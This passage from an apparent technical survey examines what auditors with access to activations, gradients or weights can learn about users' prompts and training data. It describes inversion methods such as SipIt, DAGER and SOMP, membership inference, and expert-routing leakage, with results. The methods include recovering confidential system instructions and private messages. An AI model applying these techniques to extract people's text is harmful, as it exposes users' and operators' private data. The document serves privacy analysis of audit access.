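Prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers, although the difficulty doesn't increase steadily, and even the last layer revealed some prompts in full. On a sample of these prompts, embedding recovery had an F1 of only 7.6 at layer 16.

An auditor without activations could do about as well on such short prompts, as measured by token F1. An attack that uses only the model's written outputs scored 75.9, and one that uses its next-token probabilities scored 75.2. However, they recovered fewer prompts exactly, at 16.2% and 25.4%. Both also require the attacker to train a separate model beforehand, whereas token basis selection needs no data.

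Activations have a clearer advantage on long prompts. One test prompt was a 384-token message to a counsellor about a family dispute. The earlier attack, which used the model's outputs, produced a single, unrelated sentence about tension. Token basis selection, which used activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, returned nearly the whole message, with a few errors such as "boyfriend" for "friend". In the longest test, it recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88.

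For the 25 longest prompts in each of four collections, the best F1 scores across several settings were 97.9 on mental health, 96.7 on general medicine, and 92.1 and 94.5 on the two programming collections. Every recovered prompt contained at least one error. In one comparison on the mental health prompts, adjusting the guesses in steps five times as large lowered F1 from 90.6 to 78.5.

How much an auditor can recover also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming, F1 on long programming prompts was about 99.8, and at least half of the prompts were recovered exactly. Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is a constant that Qwen models add in their attention layers, but they did not test this. On mental health prompts, F1 was 88.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and 78.5 for the 8B model with the same settings. The gap is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence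 that larger models leak more, but the result shows that size alone does not protect prompts. The attack on the larger model took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

### Without the weights

An auditor without the target model's weights can build a substitute. Most models are derived from a few public ones, and their activations remain similar to those of the public model. The auditor runs its own prompts through the target and uses the activations to identify which public model it was derived from, which Dong and colleagues did almost perfectly for three model families. The auditor then adjusts a copy of that public model until the copy's activations match the target's, and runs token basis selection on the copy.

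The other option is to train a translation model that turns activations back into text, using pairs of the auditor's own texts and their activations. Dong and colleagues used T5, a small public model, and added a module that converts the activations into a form T5 can take as input.

On short prompts from the collection used for training, the translation model had an F1 of 96.9 and recovered 61.4% exactly, better than any of the searches with the weights. On two other collections, F1 was 65.8 and 72.9, though those prompts were also three to seven times as long. For the long prompts, T5 learned from about 9,500 general requests:

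| Attack and target | F1, mental health | F1, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 | 60.4 |
| Translation, Llama-3-8B (trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B) | 78.6 | 40.6 |
| Substitute, a medical version of Llama-3-8B | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Substitute, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 16.7 |

The substitute works poorly because small differences between the copy and the target lead the search to the wrong tokens. The translation model tolerates such differences well enough to work on a sister model that was not used in its training.

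Dong and colleagues attribute the lower scores on programming prompts to the mismatch between the auditor's data and the victim's. The mental health prompts weren't in the training data either, so an auditor doesn't need text on the same topic as the victim's if both are ordinary prose. T5 itself may cause part of the drop. In the failed example they print, a database query came back full of the placeholder for unknown symbols, which a model normally produces when its vocabulary lacks a character. An attacker could avoid that by choosing another translation model.

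Searching with the weights leaves stray tokens from other languages in otherwise readable text, while translation produces fluent text that may omit whole sentences.

### Different prompts, different activations

These attacks would be limited if two prompts could produce the same activations, because nobody could then tell which prompt was the real one. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this almost never happens in standard language models. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The theorem covers even the last token's final activation alone, which differs for every possible prompt up to the model's maximum length.

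Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's activation under weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the activations is

$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

The model consists of smooth operations, so $h$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as $(\theta-2)^2$ is zero only at $\theta=2$. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which the two activations differ, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activation. Training keeps that probability at zero, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. Since there are finitely many prompts,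 the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some very long prompts must share a last-token activation, although most of them would be gibberish.

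In practice, different prompts rarely produce the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no such collisions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found none at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Injectivity guarantees that different prompts produce different activations, but those activations may differ only slightly. Von Strauss found that the activations of the prompts that are hardest to tell apart get closer together with longer contexts and coarser rounding.

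### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, for an attacker who has the weights and one layer's activations at every position. SipIt relies on the models' causal attention, which lets each position use only its own token and the ones before it, so the first activation depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on.

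In one example, the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". The attacker runs each letter through the model on its own, and only "a" produces the first activation. The attacker then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" produces the second. This takes at most six trials. If every activation depended on the whole prompt, the attacker might have to try all nine two-letter combinations.

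To recover a prompt of $T$ tokens, SipIt needs at most $T\times V$ trials, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Trying every possible prompt of that length would take $V^T$. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, SipIt needs at most 2.56 million trials instead of about $10^{102}$.

Using gradients to choose which tokens to try first shortens the search further. On Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts, trying about 270 tokens per position (about 0.2% of the vocabulary) and averaging nine minutes per prompt. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error in 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour for trying tokens in random order.

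The algorithm still works if the activations contain small errors. If the two most similar candidates at a position would produce activations 0.2 apart, an error of less than 0.1 still leaves the true token closest. But the algorithm needs the activations at every position. The last activation identifies the whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that activation alone to future work.

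### A closer look at GPT-2's last layer

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also recovers text one position at a time, using activations from the last layer of GPT-2 small. The attacker adjusts a free vector until the activation it produces matches the observed one, then lists the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector and tests them one by one. SipIt, by contrast, tests a real token after every adjustment.

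The attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustments and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 adjustments and up to 10,000 candidates. The extra adjustments probably account for around half of this gain, which Słowikowski and Majewski credit to the longer candidate list. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 adjustments were enough to reach about 84%. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the attack recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

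The slower method can help detect mistakes. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures how far the result is from the activation it received. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. An auditor could use this error to tell whether it had recovered a text exactly, without seeing the original.

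Słowikowski and Majewski also report that most failures involve common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings have many close neighbours. They recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably, which is bad for privacy because those are usually the sensitive parts. However, their evidence is a count of failures, and common words would have the most failures even if every token failed at the same rate.

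### Whose text comes back

All of these attacks recover the input that produced the activations, so an auditor that wrote the prompts gets back only its own text. An auditor with activations from real conversations can recover the users' messages and anything else in the model's context, such as earlier messages, retrieved documents or the operator's confidential instructions.

An auditor can recover training data from activations only if someone runs training records through the model for the auditor. The attacks also work on text the model has never seen, so recovering a text does not show that the model trained on it.

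Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns records into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues note that this argument does not extend to activations. In their view, anyone who stores or transmits activations is handling the user's text and should have the same obligations as for the text. For an audit, this would mean that activations from customers' conversations need the same legal basis and deletion rules as the conversations.

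### The auditor and the split-learning attacker

The closest counterpart in split learning is a label party that tries to reconstruct features from activations. The two attackers differ in what they know and what they can do:

| | Label party in split learning | Auditor with weights | Auditor without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that produced the activations | Unknown; it has to imitate them | Known | Unknown |
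| Auxiliary data | None for UnSplit; similar records for stronger attacks, often with labels | None | Thousands of texts, not necessarily on the same topic |
| Queries of its own | None; only the feature party runs the bottom model | As many as it likes | As many as the owner allows |
| Power to steer training | Yes, through the gradients it returns | None over the model in use | None over the model in use |

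The auditor's main advantage is that it can query the model. A label party never sees an activation for which it knows the input, which is why SDAR needs a simulator. An auditor that can submit text and read the activations gets matched pairs of inputs and activations, which are all the translation attack needs. Withholding the weights while allowing unlimited queries therefore gives limited protection. An auditor with neither the weights nor query access would be much worse off, unless it knew which public model the target came from. Dong and colleagues tried the search with an unadjusted Llama-3 on activations from models derived from it, and the best F1 on mental health prompts was 32.1.

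The label party has an advantage over an auditor because it can steer training, as in feature-space hijacking, while the auditor examines a finished model. Some forms of access let the auditor train a copy further, but that would expose other people's data only if the owner then ran those people's records through the copy. In practice the auditor hardly needs to steer training, because the activations of ordinary language models already preserve the input so well.

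### One activation instead of all of them

An owner could send only some of the activations. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a single vector, the last token's activation, reveals. It trains a small network to convert that vector into a form that a second language model can read, and the second model then writes out the original text. The method needs 640,000 training texts, but not the target model's weights.

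The method recovered roughly half the words from 16-token passages of Wikipedia, with overlap scores between 0.45 and 0.64 out of 1, depending on the target model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to 0.36 with 64. For a smaller Llama model, it was 0.30 with either 128 or 256 tokens, and much of that overlap may be common words that any two English texts share. The method recovered the topic better, with a score of at least 0.68 out of 1 even at 256 tokens. On short, artificial patient summaries, it kept much of the medical context but invented details, including an implausible body mass index.

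Averaging the activations over all positions is another way to pool them. Zhao and colleagues did not test averaging, but it is unlikely to be safe for short texts. Sentence embeddings, which search systems use to compare texts, are typically averages of this kind, and researchers have trained models that reconstruct text from them.

### Counts and positions

Some reduced signals still reveal most of the input text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) gave an attacker only the list of experts chosen for each token, with no activations. On an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer, the attacker recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages.

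This is less surprising given how much information the expert choices can carry. Each layer chooses 4 of 32 experts, which it can do in 35,960 ways. Each choice can therefore carry up to about 15 bits, and the choices across 24 layers can carry up to 363. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the real figure is at most 206 bits because some choices are much more common than others. Identifying a token in that model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits.

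*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that uses the same signal in a safer form. A regulator receives only the total load on each expert for a whole request, measured from GPU activity, and uses it to spot harmful requests. For kinds of harm absent from the detector's training data, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 91% of the time. In privacy tests, attackers could not reliably recover full prompts or exact sensitive details, although the totals still revealed some attributes of the input. Adding up the loads hides which token went to which expert, so the protection should be weaker for short requests. For a request of one token, the total is the same as the list that Nuriyev and Kulp decoded.

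Removing the values from an activation may not protect the input either. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) keeps only the largest 5% of the numbers in an image model's activation. This lowered the structural similarity between an attacker's reconstructions and the original images from 0.559 to 0.435. When the attacker received only the positions of those numbers, the similarity was still 0.428.

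### Probe scores

The smallest signal an auditor might accept is the score of a probe, a simple classifier that uses an activation to estimate, for instance, whether a request is dangerous. A linear probe computes $s=w\cdot h+b$ from an activation $h$, so each score gives one linear equation in the numbers of $h$. An auditor that knew the weights of 4,096 different probes could use their scores to solve for all 4,096 numbers in an activation, just as the bank in Luo and colleagues' example solved for an applicant's deposit.

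Fewer scores may be enough if the auditor also has the model's weights and receives a score for every token. It could then run SipIt on the scores, ruling out at each position every token that would have produced a different score. A score with many decimal places might leave only a few of the 128,000 tokens as candidates, while a yes-or-no verdict would leave thousands. There seem to be no published measurements of this attack.

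One score for a whole prompt is much safer. Even at 32 bits, it carries less information than two tokens, so an auditor cannot reconstruct a text of any significant length from it. An auditor who has the weights could still check a guess by running the suspected text through the model and comparing scores.

The score also reveals whatever the probe detects, which may itself be sensitive. Even a single bit of output from a probe for suicidal thoughts would disclose a user's state of mind. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live models, stores summaries of activations rather than the activations themselves and removes prompt text from its alerts by default. Its documentation still discourages using probes to infer sensitive personal traits.

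## What an auditor can recover from gradients and weights

With outputs alone, an auditor has to try one prompt after another. A gradient shows how the result would change with every part of the prompt, or with every weight, all at once. Casper and colleagues therefore list gradient-guided attacks and fine-tuning among the techniques that black-box access rules out. How much a gradient reveals about other people depends on the record used to compute it:

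| Audit method | Gradient | Record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for inputs that cause failures | Loss on a chosen answer, with respect to the prompt's embeddings | The auditor's own prompt |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | Loss with respect to the weights | The auditor's own examples |
| Membership inference | Loss with respect to the weights | A record the auditor already holds |
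| Attributing an output to training records | Loss with respect to the weights, for the output and for each training record | The auditor's prompt and the training records |
| Checking a training run | Loss with respect to the weights, for each batch | Training records |

Only attribution and training checks use records that the auditor may lack. A common way to attribute an output is the influence function, which estimates how much a training record $z_n$ contributed to an output $q$:

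$$I(q,z_n)=\nabla_\theta\ell(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z_n)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying a record's gradient by $H^{-1}$ estimates how far training on that record moved the weights. A positive score means training on $z_n$ made $q$ more likely. The owner can compute these scores itself or give the auditor the gradients of the training records.

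An auditor can check a training run by starting from a saved version of the weights, repeating some steps, and seeing whether the result matches the next saved version. This requires the training batches, so the auditor already has the raw data. An owner might withhold the batches and share only the saved weights, but with plain gradient descent and a step size of $\eta$, the auditor can still calculate the batch gradient from two consecutive versions as $(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})/\eta$. This formula doesn't apply directly to the many models trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to past gradients.

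### Recovering an input by division

The gradient of a single record can reveal the record exactly. Suppose a layer computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from an input $x$, and let $r$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$, often called the error. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=r\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}=r$$

If a linear layer's input is $x=(3,7)$ and the error at one output is 0.5, that output's weight gradient is $(1.5,\ 3.5)$ and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(3,7)$, so an auditor can recover the input without knowing the weights, the prediction or the label. In a layer with many outputs, only one needs a nonzero error for this to work. If the layer is the model's first, $x$ is the raw record. In a deeper layer, $x$ is an activation, from which an auditor with the weights can often reconstruct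 the record.

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient doesn't recover a record when the gradients are summed over several records. Suppose the batch also contains the record $(1,2)$ with an error of $-0.25$. The weight gradients add up to $(1.25,\ 3)$ and the bias gradients to 0.25, so division gives $(5,12)$, which matches neither record. CAFE separates such sums by comparing many overlapping batches, but an auditor may have only one batch.

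### Matching gradients

*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper by Zhu, Liu and Han, introduced a more general method, the gradient matching that label attacks such as ExPLoit also use. Here the attacker adjusts a whole invented batch until its gradient matches the observed one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\arg\min_{B}\;\mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B),\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B^*)\big)$$

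where $B^*$ is the private batch, $B$ the invented one and $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of distance. For text, the attacker adjusts embeddings and replaces each with the nearest token at the end.

Reconstructing inputs from gradients works much better on images than on text. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), early attacks on text were very sensitive to their random starting point. Later attacks used a language model to favour plausible sentences. One of them, LAMP, alternates between adjusting embeddings and randomly rearranging tokens. *DAGER* (2024) tested LAMP on GPT-2 with short sentences from a linguistics dataset. It measured success by ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words or tokens from 0 to 100. LAMP scored 73.3 when the gradient came from one sentence and 8.9 when it came from eight.

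### Testing every token

DAGER, the attack introduced in that paper, avoids matching gradients. It relies on the same fact as the division above. In a language model, each layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix $W_Q$, the query weights, as part of attention. If the rows of $Z$ are those activations, one per token, and $Q=ZW_Q$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q}=Z^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

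Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the tokens' activations. The attacker doesn't know the weights in those sums, but it can work out which vectors such sums can produce.

For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the private text has two tokens, with embeddings $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,1)$. In any weighted sum of these embeddings, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The gradient's columns might be $(2,-1,3)$ and $(1,1,3)$, which both satisfy this rule and are enough for the attacker to find it. The attacker then tests every token in the vocabulary. A token with the embedding $(1,1,0)$ does not satisfy the rule, so it was not in the text. A wrong token could satisfy the rule by chance, but this is very unlikely with thousands of dimensions and far fewer tokens in the text.

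The attacker tests the first layer to find which tokens occurred, then the second to find their order. In models with causal attention, the attacker extends each partial text by one token at a time and keeps the extensions whose second-layer activations also pass the test. In one GPT-2 example with a batch of 32 sentences containing 391 tokens, the first test reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

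The test stops working when the batch has as many tokens as an activation has numbers (the hidden dimension), because the weighted sums can then produce any vector and every token passes. Larger models can therefore leak more text, since their hidden dimension is larger. DAGER recovered little or nothing from batches of 128 sentences on GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768. It recovered the same batches almost perfectly on Llama-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, although each batch took over two hours.

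Models without causal attention, such as BERT, are harder to attack because every activation depends on the whole text. DAGER recovered single sentences perfectly on BERT, but its ROUGE-1 score fell to 37.1 with eight film-review sentences.

### Long texts and imprecise gradients

Two attacks from 2026 address DAGER's weaknesses. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) handles long texts mixed in one gradient. It makes a shortlist of likely tokens and builds candidate texts from them with the help of a language model. It then computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one. To find this set, it picks the candidate whose gradient matches best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the remainder. The attacker doesn't know the labels, but with two classes a wrong label only rescales or reverses a candidate's gradient, and neither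 change affects the matching.

Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096. Sixteen full-length reviews would contain 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden dimension and too many for DAGER's test. The gradient has billions of numbers, so it can still hold enough information to identify the reviews. The final matching step uses this information, and removing that step weakened the attack more than removing any other part. The shortlisting step probably contributes less with long texts, because it tests tokens separately against each attention head, a slice of the layer that is only 256 numbers wide in GPT-J. By Li and Li's formula, this test should exclude nothing once a batch has more than 256 tokens, unless the attacker ignores the weaker directions in the gradient.

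Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, deal with gradients that are slightly wrong because of rounding or added noise. DAGER accepts or rejects each token, and a small error can push a correct token over the threshold. TIGER instead starts from a random embedding and adjusts it to minimise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{15}\|u_l-P_l u_l\|^2$$

where $u_l$ is the activation that the embedding produces at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $P_l u_l$ is the closest vector that the layer's gradient allows. Errors in one layer matter less because the sum covers fifteen. The attacker must know how many texts there are and how long each one is.

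The table gives ROUGE-1 except for SOMP, whose results are in ROUGE-L, which also requires the words to be in the right order:

| Attack and model | Texts in the batch | Length of each text | Score | DAGER on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, Llama-2 7B | 128 | Mostly 4 to 27 words | 98.2 to 99.7 | – |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 1 | 512 tokens | 100 | – |
| SOMP, GPT-J-6B | 4 | Up to 512 tokens | 89.3 | 58.4 |
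| SOMP, GPT-J-6B | 16 | Up to 512 tokens | 76.4 | 31.6 |
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B | 8 | 16 tokens | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, 16-bit gradients | 4 | 16 tokens | 94.5 | 0 |
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B, slight noise | 8 | 16 tokens | 83.9 | 0 |
| TIGER, EmbeddingGemma-300M | 16 | 16 tokens | 60.3 | – |

The two zeros probably overstate DAGER's fragility. The DAGER paper reported scores above 99 on Llama models at 16-bit precision. Kalikman and colleagues set DAGER's first threshold at $10^{-5}$. An attacker who expected errors could loosen it, though more wrong tokens would then pass.

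On EmbeddingGemma, which lacks causal attention, TIGER scored 64.5 in ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 in ROUGE-L for a single text of 256 tokens, so it recovered many of the right tokens but in the wrong order. Like DAGER, TIGER loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. Li and Li report that SOMP recovered some meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, but they did not test it against full differentially private training.

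### Which audit gradients are within reach

Attribution is the audit method most vulnerable to data recovery if the owner hands over a separate gradient for each training record. Each gradient then comes from a single text, which is the easiest case for attacks that reconstruct text from gradients. DAGER recovered a 512-token legal text without error from one such gradient. A single loss value for the same text would reveal far less, possibly almost nothing.

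Gradients from fine-tuning can also expose training data, because fine-tuning often uses small batches. The attacker does not need weights saved at consecutive steps. In one of DAGER's tests, the attacker saw only the total change in GPT-2's weights after 40 training steps (ten passes through 16 sentences, in batches of four), and the attack still scored 95.4. It also scored about 94 to 95 on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

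Pretraining, the first, large-scale stage of training, is much safer. Developers commonly use batches of millions of tokens, hundreds of times more than a typical hidden dimension, and none of these attacks has recovered text from such a batch. An auditor that receives only one total gradient per pretraining step is therefore unlikely to recover training data from it. This protection disappears if the owner splits the total into separate gradients for each record or device.

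Attribution systems often compress gradients to save space. A common method is random projection, which replaces a gradient with a few thousand random combinations of its numbers while roughly preserving the similarity between gradients. DAGER's test needs the full gradient matrix, so it would not work on the compressed version. As with probe scores, an auditor with the weights could still use the compressed gradient to check a suspected text.

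### Membership from the auditor's own inputs

An auditor that runs only its own inputs can learn about the training data only through the weights, and access to the model's internals usually adds much less to what the outputs reveal. Most of the evidence comes from membership inference, in which the auditor already has a record and tests whether the model was trained on it. This yes-or-no answer can be sensitive. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

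Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) reasoned in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* that a record's gradient can reveal whether the model was trained on it. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, which pushes those records' gradients towards zero. Records the model was not trained on tend to have larger gradients. The attacker computes the gradient of each candidate record and trains a second network to tell members from non-members, using some records whose membership the attacker already knows.

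One test of membership inference used a publicly available image classifier that was right on 82% of new images. Half of the candidate images were members, meaning the classifier had been trained on them. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs identified membership correctly 54.5% of the time, and an attack that used gradients did so 74.3% of the time. Using activations as well as outputs barely improved on outputs alone. Early layers detect simple features that members and non-members share, and the last layers contain roughly the same information about membership as the output.

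Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that the best possible attack needs only the loss, which an auditor can calculate from the model's output and the correct answer. They assume that training is random and that the probability of ending with weights $\theta$ depends only on the total loss on the training set $D$:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{z\in D}\ell(\theta;z)\Big)$$

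where $T$ measures how random the training is. To decide whether a record $z$ was included, the attacker compares how probable the weights are with and without it. All the other losses cancel, leaving

$$\ln\frac{p(\theta\mid D\cup\{z\})}{p(\theta\mid D)}=-\frac{\ell(\theta;z)}{T}+c(z)$$

The last term does not depend on the model's weights. It corrects for the record's difficulty, because a low loss on an easy record is weak evidence that it was in the training set. The weights affect the answer only through $\ell(\theta;z)$, so white-box access adds nothing under this assumption. This conclusion is still influential. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones and studies only black-box attacks.

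In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, does not produce the distribution above because it takes a limited number of steps of noticeable size. Using a more realistic model of training, they derive a score that also depends on the record's gradient, the Hessian and the gradients of the other training records.

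The most useful part of the score compares the record's gradient with the sum of the gradients of all the other training records. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training records sum to roughly zero, so a member's gradient is roughly the opposite of the sum of the others. Suppose a model has one weight and three training records, whose gradients are 2, $-3$ and 1. To test the third record, the auditor adds the other two gradients and gets $-1$, the opposite of the third record's gradient. For an outside record that also has a gradient of 1, the training gradients sum to 0, which doesn't match. An auditor missing the record with gradient $-3$ would get 2 when testing the third record, and would see no match even though that record is a member.

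Suri and colleagues turned the score into the Inverse Hessian Attack and compared it with LiRA, a strong attack that uses only outputs. LiRA trains many models with and without the candidate record and checks which group the target resembles. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 means guessing:

| Data and network | LiRA (outputs) | Inverse Hessian (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, two layers | 0.644 | 0.703 |
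| Clothing images, two layers | 0.578 | 0.594 |
| Odd or even digits, one layer | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Smaller set of shopping records, two layers | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Smaller set of shopping records, four layers | 0.843 | 0.691 |

On the full shopping records, the attack with weights has a larger advantage over LiRA when few false alarms are allowed than it does in AUC. When an auditor tolerates false alarms for only 1% of non-members, the attack with weights finds 13.7% of members and LiRA finds 4.7%. But weights did not help on the digits, and the difference on the clothing images is within the margin of error. On the four-layer network, LiRA was clearly better, even after Suri and colleagues retuned their attack and raised its AUC to 0.768.

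The Inverse Hessian Attack also needs every other training record. On the smaller set with two layers, its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733, slightly below LiRA's, when the auditor had only 90% of the other records. An auditor with that much training data has little left to discover, so the attack is more useful for measuring a leak than for exploiting one. Suri and colleagues intend it for audits, and it doesn't require the auditor to train reference models. However, the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 22,500 weights needs about 500 million entries, and an 8-billion-weight language model would need $6.4\times10^{19}$. Approximations avoid storing the Hessian, but they took 85 seconds per record even on the small network.

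Together, the two arguments show that the loss is not always enough, but they don't show how much information it leaves out. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good the best output-only attack could be. The 20-point gain that Nasr and colleagues found is also partly due to a weak comparison, since LiRA came later and outperforms the earlier gradient-based attacks, according to Suri and colleagues.

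### Membership in large language models

Membership is harder to detect in large language models. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more and repeats most texts only a few times, if at all, so each text has little effect on the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several output-based attacks on models whose training data is public. In most cases, the attacks did barely better than guessing.

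Some earlier successes of membership inference attacks came from badly chosen test data. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles about older events as members and articles about events that happened after the model was trained as non-members. Anyone can separate the two groups by looking for recent dates, without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that such methods outperformed the published attacks on several benchmarks. An auditor that relied on these attacks might conclude that a model had trained on a text merely because the text was old.

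A fair test draws members and non-members at random from the same collection. Hayes and colleagues did this in 2025 with language models of up to a billion weights, training many reference models for the LiRA attack. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. These tests used the probabilities that models assign to text, so they don't show how much gradients would add. Fine-tuning data is probably easier to detect, because developers often use a small dataset and train on it several times.

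### From weights back to training data

Membership inference needs a candidate record. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, ask what an auditor can learn about fine-tuning data without one. They assume the auditor has the model's weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, and after, $\theta_f$, both of which are public for many open models. The difference between these weights is the combined effect of all the training steps. If training took a single step of plain gradient descent, the difference would be proportional to a batch gradient, and the attacks on gradients would apply. The contributions of individual records are much harder to separate after thousands of steps.

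Morris and colleagues therefore do not try to reconstruct the texts. Their method, SELECT, searches a large public collection for a set $S$ of texts that would have moved the weights in the same direction:

$$\arg\max_{S}\;\sum_{x\in S}-\nabla_\theta\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient, though the paper's formula omits it. SELECT adds one text at a time and repeats the calculation at points between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$. It uses only the last layer's gradients, compressed by random projection. In classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

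To judge the selection, Morris and colleagues trained a new model on 1,000 selected texts. They compared it with models trained on random texts, on the texts that the fine-tuned model found most probable, and on the true data. Choosing probable texts requires only the model's outputs, so that column shows how much the weights add:

| Task | Random texts | Most probable texts | SELECT | True data |
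|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (accuracy) | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 54.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web text, 3-billion-weight Llama (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web text, 1-billion-weight Llama (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Weights gave the best selection in every task, with the largest gain on news topics. On the smaller Llama model, the weights added almost nothing to the outputs.

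These results measure how useful the selected texts are for training, not how closely they match the private ones. On news topics, the distance from the true data was 1.07 for texts chosen by SELECT, only slightly less than the 1.11 for random texts, while a selection made entirely of true records scored 0.685. On the Llama models, the distance hardly changed. An auditor can use the method to learn what kind of data shaped a model, but not to recover the private records themselves.

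The selection method can return the true fine-tuning texts if they are already in the pool. When Morris and colleagues mixed those texts into the pool in different proportions, the selection became more accurate and closer to the original data as the share of true texts grew. An auditor who already had a leaked database could use the weights to help identify which of its records a company had trained on.

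An auditor can extract training passages from a model's outputs by prompting alone, whereas SELECT requires two full sets of weights and can only choose among texts the auditor already has.

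## Fairness audits in which another party holds the protected attribute

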